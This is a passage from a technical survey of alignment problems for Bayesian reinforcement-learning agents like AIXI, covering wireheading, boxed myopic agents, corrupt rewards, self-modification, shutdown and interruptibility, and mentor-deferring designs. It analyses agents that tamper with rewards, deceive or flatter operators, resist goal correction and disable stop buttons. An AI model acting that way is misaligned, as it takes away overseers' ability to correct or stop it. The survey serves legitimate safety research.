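*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* sorts the ways such agents go wrong, and the repairs, by the source of the reward. The programmers may write a reward function in advance, a human may give rewards directly, or the agent may learn a reward function from people as it acts. In this report, Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, also define misalignment as

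$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\,|\dot u - \tilde u|\;\big|\;\mathrm{do}(\pi_1 = \pi)\big]$$

Here $\tilde u$ is the utility the agent maximises, $\dot u$ is the designer's utility, and both are on the same scale. The expectation is over what happens in the true environment $\mu$ if the agent starts with policy $\pi$. Misalignment therefore depends on the agent's behaviour as well as its reward function. For example, a camera may measure cleanliness well if a robot only cleans, but badly if the robot holds photographs up to the camera.

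### Utilities defined over a world model

A designer who writes the goal in advance can define it over the state of the world instead of the agent's percepts. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent should first use its history to learn a model of the environment. A model-based utility function then assigns a value to the states that the model infers:

$$\text{value of a plan} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma_t\, u(s_t)\right]$$

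Here, $u(s_t)$ replaces AIXI's reward $r_t$. Suppose the cleaning robot's utility is 1 when its model describes the room as clean and 0 otherwise. The robot predicts that the photograph would change the camera's image but leave the room dirty, so it gives the plan a value of 0. Blocking the camera would also make cleaning harder, so the robot has a reason to keep its view clear.

This removes the incentive for deception only if the model represents the room correctly. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad one would have simpler problems than wireheading, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

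That reply does not address a difficulty specific to universal agents, whose hypotheses are arbitrary programs. Two programs can make the same predictions but represent the room in different ways, or not represent it as a separate object at all. The designer would have to write a utility function that identifies the room's cleanliness inside every program that gains significant weight. If the function identified the camera's image by mistake, the robot would again hold photographs up to the camera.

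A programmed reward function is also software that an agent might rewrite. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) proposes an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, which removes the incentive to replace that function.

### A short horizon and a sealed room

When a human gives the rewards, the designer can remove the agent's reason to seek power without changing its goal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed this way, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1.

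The agent acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps and chooses its actions to maximise only the reward in the current episode. If the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends. Any influence the agent gains over the outside world therefore comes too late to affect that reward.

In the cleaning example, the robot would give up 50 steps of reward to lock out its supervisor because it would gain 950 later. BoMAI places no value on a plan that takes effect only after the door opens, even if it knows exactly how to carry out the plan and the plan would bring a lot of reward in later episodes. The short horizon conflicts with the fourth assumption of the 2022 argument, because the agent has little time to make up the reward it loses by running a test. The sealed room conflicts with the fifth, because it gives reason to think the agent cannot use the outside world to control its reward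 during the episode.

To learn what earns reward, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose all the actions for an episode. The probability of this is

$$p_{\text{exp}} = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \text{expected information gain}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In the remaining episodes, the agent follows the best plan according to its single most probable world model.

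Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of $p_{\text{exp}}^2$ over all episodes is finite. With probability 1, the chance of calling the mentor therefore exceeds 10 per cent in only finitely many episodes. This is because the agent has a limited amount to learn and calls the mentor only when it expects to learn something. They also prove that, in the limit, the agent's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's. Both theorems require that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

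The safety argument is harder to make exact, because the agent acts on its world model, which may be wrong. A model could predict the operator's rewards correctly inside the room and also predict, falsely, that events outside determine them. To give such models less weight, Cohen and colleagues use a prior that penalises models for the memory they need. They assume that a model which tracks the relevant outside events needs more memory than one that leaves them out. On this assumption, they show that the agent probably loses its incentive for outside power as it learns. The result does not cover the early episodes.

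The operator is inside the room, so BoMAI still has an incentive to win high rewards by flattery or deception. A research proposal might impress the operator and turn out months later to be useless or dangerous, without reducing the agent's reward. BoMAI also has no incentive to cause or prevent harm outside the room. Designers cannot use it directly for a task longer than one episode unless a person can judge each part separately.

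### Learning what to value

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed that an agent should treat the right utility function as unknown and learn about it from evidence. After a history $h$, a value-learning agent chooses

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h a) \sum_U P(U \mid h')\, U(h')$$

where $h'$ runs over possible future histories and $U$ over possible utility functions. A reward can serve as evidence about $U$, but the agent does not maximise it. If the agent knows that a photograph caused a high reward, it can treat the reward as uninformative.

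The proposal depends on the term $P(U \mid h')$, which specifies what each history indicates about people's values. If the designer always counts high rewards as evidence of success, the agent will hold up the photograph to obtain that evidence. Dewey's framework allows better rules for interpreting rewards but does not provide any.

Value reinforcement learning, which Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2016, constrains the agent's actions. Suppose the robot believes there is a 10 per cent chance that people value a photograph in front of the camera, in which case the utility is 1 rather than 0. Its world model predicts with certainty that the photograph will produce a reward of 1. If the robot treats every reward as an accurate measure of utility, it expects to conclude afterwards that the utility is 1. It therefore prefers the photograph to cleaning, which it values at 0.8, although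 its current beliefs give the photograph an expected utility of 0.1.

Under the constraint, the agent may take an action only if two predictions agree. Let $B(r \mid a)$ be the probability of reward $r$ according to the world model, and let $C(r \mid a)$ be its probability if rewards report utility honestly. For the photograph, a reward of 1 has probability 1 under $B$ and 0.1 under $C$, so the constraint rules it out. When the two predictions agree,

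$$\sum_r B(r\mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid a,r] = \sum_r C(r\mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid a,r] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$$

The left-hand side is what the agent expects its estimate of utility to be after it sees the reward, and the right-hand side is its current estimate. Because the two are equal, the agent cannot make an action look better by producing misleading evidence, so the designer doesn't need to list which actions count as wireheading.

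However, the agent can detect the mismatch only if it knows that the photograph would affect the reward. It also needs sensible initial beliefs about utility. If the robot were already certain that people value photographs in front of the camera, the two predictions would agree and it would hold up a photograph.

### Rewards that may be false

In both learning proposals, the agent needs some independent reason to doubt a false reward. In 2017 Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proved that no agent can do well without such a reason. They studied corrupt-reward decision processes, in which each state has a true reward, which the designer cares about, and an observed reward, which may differ from it. The agent sees only the observed reward.

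Suppose an agent can spend each of 10 steps in either of two rooms. It observes a reward of 1 in room A and 0 in room B. In one possible world, these rewards are true. In another, the true rewards are 0 in room A and 1 in room B, and a sensor fault swaps them. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it cannot learn which room is better. If it spends $k$ steps in room A, it earns a true reward of $k$ in the first world and $10-k$ in the second. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible total of 10, is therefore at least 5 in one of the worlds.

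The general theorem is that if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. More observations of the same kind do not help, because the true and swapped rewards still look identical.

Designers can avoid this result by assuming that corruption is limited. Suppose 20 states have a true and observed reward of 0.8, and one corrupt state has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that maximises observed reward goes to the corrupt state and gets a true reward of 0. An agent that picks at random among the 21 states gets an average true reward of about 0.76. But picking at random works only if corrupt states are a small share of the states with high observed rewards, and an agent that can create many false rewards could increase that share.

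Another way to avoid corrupted reward is to get information about each state from elsewhere, which Everitt and Hutter call decoupled reward data. In an ordinary reward process, an agent that holds a photograph in front of its camera learns the value of doing so only through that camera. A person in the next room could report on the same situation without using the camera. If seven sources report on each state and at most three can be wrong, at least four are right and the majority gives the true reward. The designer still has to ensure that the agent cannot corrupt a fourth source.

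## Self-modification, death and shutdown

An agent that runs on a computer may find a way to change its own program. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent agent would not use this ability to change its goal. A robot that wants a clean room can expect a cleaner room if its future self wants one too, so changing its goal would be a loss by its present standards. If Omohundro is right, designers need not worry that an agent will replace its task with a trivial one, but the agent would also resist anyone who tried to correct a mistake in its goal.

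Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) state the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They find that it holds for an agent that predicts how each change to itself would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its current goal. It fails for two other kinds of agent, which designers could easily build if they overlooked self-modification.

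### Two models of self-modification

In the policy model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy it will follow from the next step on. In the utility model, the agent instead chooses its next utility function, which it then acts to maximise. A utility function scores each history between 0 and 1, and reinforcement learning is the special case where the score is the latest reward.

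Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a single policy already covers everything the agent might learn.

In the policy model, a policy must respond to every possible history, and these histories include the agent's earlier choices of policy. If the agent could choose any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose among names for policies, such as computer programs, and some policies have no name.

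They measure performance by the original utility function, $u_1$, whatever the agent later comes to want.

### Three ways to value a change

Suppose that an agent with policy $\pi$ and utility function $u_t$ considers an action that would install the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ or the utility function $u_{t+1}$. With discount factor $\gamma$, it could value the action in three ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
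\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\big]
\end{aligned}$$

In each line, $V$ is the value of the remaining steps, calculated in the same way. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts that the newly installed policy will choose its actions.

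Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that a cleaning robot has 100 steps left and scores 0.8 per step for its work. It has three options:

- It can clean as usual.
- It can delete its route planner, which frees enough memory to score 1 at this step. Afterwards it will wander at random and score 0.1 per step.
- It can spend this step, for a score of 0, replacing its utility function with one that always equals 1. It will then have no reason to clean, and by the original standard it will score 0.1 per step.

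| Option | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean as usual | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Delete the route planner | 80.2 | 80.2 | 10.9 |
| Replace the utility function | 100 | 79.2 | 9.9 |

The hedonistic robot replaces its utility function so that its future self will give every step the top score. The ignorant robot deletes its route planner because it expects to keep scoring 0.8 without the planner. Only the realistic robot keeps cleaning.

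### What the theorems prove

Installing the utility function that equals 1 everywhere is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, since no policy can score higher. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. Instead of a move, it submits a command that replaces its utility function. It may then do nothing of interest, or act only to survive and to stop people from restoring the old function.

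An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two plans involve the same actions in the world and differ only in which policy they install, the agent gives them the same value, so it may install a harmful policy by accident. AIXI reasons in the same way, so it does not avoid walking past a magnet that would scramble its processor.

The theorem about realistic agents is the formal version of Omohundro's argument. If the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic standard, then every later policy $\pi_t$ does equally well by the original utility function:

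$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h, \pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h, \pi_1(h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is any history the agent actually reaches, and $Q_1^{\text{re}}$ is the realistic value of an action under $u_1$. To see why, suppose the agent installed a policy that would act badly after some possible next percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so this policy would have lower expected utility than the old one. Installing it would therefore contradict the assumption that the agent was acting optimally. The same argument applies at every later step.

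Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal agent never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers every optimal agent, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem relies on the demanding assumptions that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, that it optimises perfectly, and that neither its utility nor its percepts depend on the modifications themselves. The theorem also does not cover changes outside the agent. A realistic chess program would not change its utility function but might still tamper with the board program that reports its wins.

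In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied self-modifying versions of AIXI. In what they called the Simpleton Gambit, the environment promises the agent maximal reward forever if it turns itself into a simpleton that always takes the same action. An agent that seeks reward and believes the promise has every reason to accept, because reward is its only goal. Protecting a goal therefore does not ensure that the agent stays competent. An agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to refuse, because a simpleton learns very little.

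### The cost of a protected goal

A realistic agent protects $u_1$ even if the designers made a mistake in writing it. Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot want to give it a different task. By the robot's current standards, the change would lower its score from 80 to 10, so it would give up as much as 70 points to prevent the change.

Everitt and colleagues mention two related problems. A realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want will prefer to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. And if designers make an agent explore more than it considers worthwhile, it may remove the exploration.

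Daniel Dewey's value-learning agent avoids the first of these problems because it uses a fixed rule to update its conclusions about people's values as new evidence arrives. If that rule is wrong, however, the agent has the same reason to protect it.

### Agents that make small mistakes

No computable agent optimises perfectly in every environment. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to the theorem about realistic agents when the agent falls slightly short. They call an agent an $\varepsilon$-optimiser if the expected value of its choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. After $t-1$ steps of possible self-modification, its expected loss from that point on can be as large as

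$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most the agent could ever earn. The first comes from discounting, because a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ reduces value at step 1 by only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. An agent that tolerates a loss of $\varepsilon$ at step 1 therefore also tolerates a much larger loss later.

Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so that the agent can earn at most 100. The possible loss is about 1 at step 460 and reaches 100 at step 918. For example, the agent might install a policy that works perfectly for 917 steps and then earns nothing. Measured at the start, the loss is less than 0.01. An $\varepsilon$-optimiser that cannot modify itself never loses more than 0.01 in any situation, because it has to choose well again at each step. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster, and with $\gamma = 0.9$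 the agent can lose everything by step 67.

The formula gives an average over histories, and some histories can be far worse. In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent could install a policy that fails completely after a percept that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. The expected loss is again below 0.01, but an agent that sees this percept loses everything from then on.

Errors in knowledge behave differently. If a perfect optimiser has a slightly wrong utility function, world model or discount factor, self-modification does not make its losses grow, since it never installs a policy that looks worse by its own beliefs. The losses can still be large from the start. For $\gamma = 0.99$, a utility function that is off by at most 0.01 per step can cost the agent up to 2 out of 100. If the probabilities in its world model are off by at most 1 percentage point per step, the bound is

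$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} \approx 99.5$$

Tětek and colleagues prove that this bound is at most twice the true worst case, so the agent may lose about half of what it could earn. An error of 0.01 percentage points lowers the bound to about 2. The two kinds of error therefore differ in their growth over time, and a perfect optimiser with a mediocre world model is not safe either.

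These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decline so fast. They also leave out any mechanism that lets people correct the agent. If people value the future exactly as the discounted sum does, the decline reduces the total value they receive by at most $\varepsilon$. The decline is serious if designers chose the discount only to make planning easier and want the agent to work as well at step 918 as at step 1. Telling the agent about its own imprecision might not help, because it could make the same errors when reasoning about that imprecision.

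### The Gödel machine and Löb's theorem

One way to prevent bad changes is to require a proof. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. If its axioms describe its hardware and the world correctly, the machine will not replace a working policy with one that can be expected to fail later.

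The demand for proof creates a difficulty when the new version will go on making decisions of its own. Suppose that an agent acts only after proving that an action is safe, and that it wants to build a more capable successor which follows the same rule. It cannot foresee each of the successor's decisions, so it needs a general argument: whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Let $T$ be the mathematical theory that both of them use, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The agent then has to prove in $T$ that

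$$\Box(\text{action } b \text{ is safe}) \rightarrow (\text{action } b \text{ is safe})$$

for every action $b$ that the successor might take. But by Löb's theorem, which also causes the trouble with the 5-dollar bill, $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$. The agent would have to prove the safety of each action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work things out for itself.

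Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An agent can get around it by using a stronger theory than its successor does. If the agent's theory is $T$ plus the assumption that everything $T$ proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses plain $T$. But that successor can approve only successors with a still weaker theory. An agent that starts with 100 such assumptions, stacked, can approve a chain of 100 successors, each with one fewer assumption than the one before, and then the chain ends.

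Despite this obstacle, a Gödel machine can adopt a change whose effects it can calculate in full, such as a faster sorting routine. It has trouble with the most important changes, which would make the new version reason in ways the old one can't predict. People face a similar limit in principle, but they trust one another on the basis of evidence and experience. An agent that accepted strong evidence instead of proof could do the same, but it would then be exposed to the small errors that Tětek and colleagues analyse.

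### Automatic checks on self-improvement

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic check on an agent's updates can be both sound (accepting only real improvements) and complete (accepting all of them), whether or not it uses proofs. The result covers any gate, meaning a program that receives the current agent and a proposed update and always halts with a decision to accept or reject.

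In their proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current agent scores 0. The proposed update runs the gate on its own code, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts an update that is no improvement or rejects one that is. The same construction defeats every computable predictor.

Relaxing the requirements on the gate does not make them achievable. A gate might only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one, and be allowed to read the program that generates the list. Moser and colleagues show that this program can still include a proposal designed to defeat the gate. Letting the gate use random numbers and make errors up to a third of the time does not help either, because an ordinary program could calculate such a gate's exact probabilities and use them to act as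 a sound and complete gate, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes a harmful proposal harder to find, but the proposal still exists.

A gate can easily meet one of the two conditions. The Gödel machine is sound if its proof system is, but it must miss infinitely many real improvements. A program can list every update that has a proof, but no program can list every real improvement, because confirming one may require knowing that the old agent would run forever without printing anything. If the Gödel machine missed only finitely many, a programmer could add them to the list of provable updates and get a complete list, which is impossible.

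Limits on time and on the number of proposals restore the guarantees, but only for a score measured within the time limit, which can rise while the agent solves fewer tasks overall. Suppose an agent solves 10 tasks slowly, so that it scores 0 on a benchmark with a short timeout. The first update solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all. The benchmark score rises to 1 while the true number of solved tasks falls to 9. After five such updates, both numbers are 5. This happens even though the gate works correctly at every step and there is no attempt at deception. An occasional test with a longer timeout would reveal the loss.

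Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are classical, and for a single accept-or-reject decision the result is close to Rice's theorem on the undecidability of program behaviour. The result also has limited practical importance, since a designer can accept a gate that rejects many good updates. But it does mean that an agent relying only on an automatic check cannot improve itself safely without missing some good updates. The result does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

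### Death as missing probability

A change to an agent's program may also end the agent. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the probability missing from a semimeasure as the probability that the agent dies:

$$L_\nu(h a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h a)$$

Here $\nu(e \mid ha)$ is the probability of percept $e$ if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$. If no percept arrives, the agent has no complete history to respond to, so it never acts again.

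Martin and colleagues prove that an agent values this kind of death the same as a permanent state with a reward of 0, because futures that never happen add nothing to the expected total reward. Nobody has to program the 0, and the agent can take death into account without having a concept of it.

In most of reinforcement learning, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, because it shifts the value of every option equally. Here it can, because the value of death stays at 0 while all the other values move. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.4 at each of its next 10 steps but can instead end its life at once. Its designers then lower every reward by 1, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1.

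| How the agent models death | Value of 10 more steps | Value of dying now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing probability, original rewards | 4 | 0 | Live |
| Missing probability, rewards lowered by 1 | −6 | 0 | Die |
| A state with its own reward, also lowered by 1 | −6 | −10 | Live |

Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that would kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

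Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could give an agent negative rewards as a safety device, so that it destroys itself once it becomes capable enough to find out how. Existing tripwire proposals require somebody to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a clever agent might get around it. An agent that wants to die has no reason to try. Martin and colleagues admit that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and would need a safe way to end its life. Without one, it might provoke people into destroying it, and causing serious harm could be the easiest way to do that.

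### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death. Its estimate for its own course of action falls towards zero as it survives, even if the real danger remains. Suppose it starts by considering two worlds equally likely. Both produce the same percepts, but in the dangerous one the agent dies with probability 0.1 at each step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9. After 50 steps the odds are about 1 to 194, and the agent puts its risk of dying at the next step at 0.05 per cent, although the risk is still 10 per cent if it is in the dangerous world.

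The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly, since survival is evidence for the safe world. But only the agent's death could have been evidence for the dangerous one, and the agent can never learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues point out that the more risk an agent survives, the more confident it becomes that it faces none.

This does not make AIXI believe that it is immortal. Suppose one action is always safe and another is a jump off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, the world where the jump is fatal and the world where it is harmless predict the same percepts, so their relative odds stay as the prior set them. An agent can therefore keep believing in a danger it avoids, though it gradually stops believing in a small risk that it takes every day.

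### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability is related to death. It comes from programs that stop producing output, and such a program may have nothing more to predict. On this view, the missing probability measures how much the agent does not know.

An ignorant agent in this sense has a whole set of beliefs in place of one. The set contains every proper probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure $\nu$ does, so it includes every way of sharing out the missing part. Wyeth and Hutter value a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set:

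$$\min_{p\,\in\,\text{Core}(\nu)} \mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

The set is called Core($\nu$), and the Choquet integral computes this minimum directly from $\nu$. The formula works for any continuous utility function $u$ over histories, where continuity roughly means that events in the very distant future matter very little. An optimal policy always exists for such a $u$.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst case after a program stops producing output is a reward of 0 forever. The resulting value is the one AIXI already uses, so the ordinary definition is compatible with both interpretations.

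In other cases they can lead to opposite choices. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a probability of 1/2 each time of ending the interaction first. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If the end is death, always taking action 2 has a value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

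so the agent plays safe. If the end only means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward from then on, which in this environment is 1. It therefore counts on at least 1 at every step, and action 2 has a value of $1 + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$. The agent now prefers the action that may end its life.

If every reward is lowered by 1, both values fall by 1 under the ignorance reading, and the agent still prefers action 2. Under the death reading, action 1 has a value of 0 and action 2 a value of 1/3, so the preference reverses. Treating missing probability as ignorance removes the odd dependence on the reward range, and an agent with only negative rewards no longer seeks death. But the example shows that worst-case reasoning isn't always cautious, because if the interaction really ends, the agent has counted on rewards that will never come. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards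 would correct this.

Interpreting missing probability as ignorance also has a computational advantage. If a computer can approximate the utility function from below, it can do the same for the value of the best policy, which is not true in general when missing probability is interpreted as death. Wyeth and Hutter leave the matter open. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, but they add that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Designers who want an agent to have a particular attitude to its own death would do better to state it in the utility function than to rely on a side effect of programs that stop producing output.

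### Interrupting an agent safely

People who supervise an agent usually want to be able to stop it without giving it an incentive to avoid or seek death. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong study interruptions in which an operator presses a button and a safe policy temporarily determines the agent's actions. They want an agent that does not learn to prevent the button from being pressed or to get it pressed.

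In an example with invented numbers, a warehouse robot can earn a total reward of 0.6 by sorting boxes indoors for two steps. It can instead earn 1 by going outside at the first step and bringing in a delivery at the second. It rains on half of its trips, and the operator then presses a button that makes the robot return without the delivery or any reward. A robot that learns from what actually happens gives going outside a value of 0.5, so it stays indoors. It would also gain by disabling the button, because going outside would then be worth 1.

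Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Sarsa, a standard one, updates the value of an action using the action that actually comes next, so the forced returns lower the value of going outside. Q-learning, also standard, uses the best action available next, even if a different action follows. It learns from the dry days that bringing in a delivery is worth 1 and gives going outside the same value. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions, meaning that in the long run it learns to behave as if nobody would interrupt it again. A small change to Sarsa gives it the same property.

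They also show that designers can make an idealised, uncomputable agent safely interruptible in all deterministic computable environments. Ordinary AIXI would not be enough, because the definition requires the agent to find the best uninterrupted behaviour, and AIXI can stop exploring too early. The agent must therefore keep exploring, which is dangerous in environments with traps. The operator must also leave the agent alone often enough for it to learn what would have happened without an interruption.

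The theorem describes the long run, so an agent may still learn to avoid the button for a while. It covers pauses but not permanent shutdown, after which there is no long run. Its protection also comes from the learning rule. An agent that plans with a model of the world could predict the operator's behaviour like any other event, and a realistic agent that expected to lose reward would have the usual reason to prevent the interruption.

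An agent that is perfectly indifferent to interruption still has no reason to keep the stop button working. It might cut the button's cable while moving furniture, or build a successor without a button. The operator also has to recognise a dangerous action in time to stop it.

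## Agents that defer when a situation is new

An agent with a universal prior can never rule out that its next new experience will end in disaster. Suppose a robot has never opened a certain valve. Its experience fits the true world and also fits an altered world that is identical until the valve first opens, then gives reward 0 forever. If the rule about the valve adds 10 bits to the program that describes the world, the altered world keeps about a thousandth of the true world's weight until someone opens the valve.

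AIXI averages over its hypotheses, so a small doubt rarely affects its choices. Some researchers have designed agents that give such a doubt far more influence and hand control to a mentor when the doubt becomes too strong. The mentor then explores for the agent, which cannot explore safely on its own in a world with traps.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst. It ranks its world models by their current probability and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest value in the worst of these worlds:

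$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history and $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of worlds the agent has selected. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 0.8 per step with its usual detergent. It considers two possible worlds. In the first, which has probability 0.97, a new mixture would earn 1 per step. In the second, which has probability 0.03, the mixture would earn 0 forever. AIXI values the mixture at 0.97 and uses it. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ considers only the first world, so it uses the mixture too. With $\beta = 0.98$ it has to include the second world, so it values the mixture at 0 and keeps its usual detergent.

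An agent this cautious would rarely discover anything, so a mentor sometimes acts for it. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

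Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. They do not show how quickly either happens. The proofs assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's policy, and that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognise from the history within the time limit that applies to the agent's hypotheses. Let $\mu_E$ be the altered world for this event, in which every reward after $E$ is 0. The probability that the agent itself ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

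$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of the altered world. As long as $\mu_E$ is in the selected set, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers. The altered world could drop out of the set only if misleading percepts greatly reduced its weight. This is unlikely, because the true world's weight has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its initial value, and the altered world's weight moves in step with it.

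The designers do not have to describe the event, or even be able to recognise it when it happens. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the true world has a weight of $2^{-10}$ and the extra rule takes 10 bits to encode, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-8}$. A period in which the mentor chooses every action would help. If it raised the true world's weight to 1/2, a $1-\beta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ would be enough.

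Pessimism might also discourage wireheading, as in the earlier example of the robot that could hold a photograph of a clean room in front of its camera. If the robot takes seriously the hypothesis that its reward depends on the actual room, holding up the photograph has a worst-case value of 0, so the robot has no reason to try it even once. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument.

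The agent can act differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, choosing heads brings a reward of 1 and choosing tails brings 1/2, and the mentor decides by tossing a fair coin. They prove that in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is. An observer who suspects that a biased coin is making the choices will therefore eventually become 99 per cent certain of it. If the mentor made every choice, this would happen only with a small probability.

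The example also shows a weakness in relying on the mentor. The observer becoming 99 per cent certain is an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not take the last step towards it. Since the event is bound to happen anyway, the mentor probably takes that step, with an ordinary coin toss, after the agent's earlier choices have made it possible. A mentor who would almost never cause an event alone may therefore cause it after taking over from the agent.

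### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen achieve a similar effect with a simpler design, the Golden Handcuffs agent. It averages over its hypotheses as AIXI does. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the hypotheses can predict rewards as low as $-L$ for some large number $L$. Once the agent is used to good rewards, trying something new could raise them only slightly but, according to some hypotheses, might lower them greatly.

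Let $q$ be the probability that every reward from now on will be $-L$. The agent's value, which is a weighted average of future rewards, is then at most

$$1 - (L+1)\,q$$

With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2 per cent lowers the value from 1 to −1. In AIXI, the same probability of a permanent reward of 0 would lower the value only from 1 to 0.998.

At step $t$, the agent decides who will act as follows:

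1. If a mentor is partway through an episode, that mentor continues.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest value it can expect. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. In addition, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for $\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
4. If no mentor has taken over, the optimiser acts. This is the part of the agent that maximises expected reward.

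The random episodes let the agent learn strategies that the optimiser would never try. These episodes become rarer but longer over time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, at step 1,000 an episode begins with probability 10 per cent and lasts about 12 steps. At step one million, the probability is 1 per cent and the length is 23 steps, so mentors are in control about a fifth of the time. By step one trillion, they are in control less than half a per cent of the time.

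### Which moments count as new

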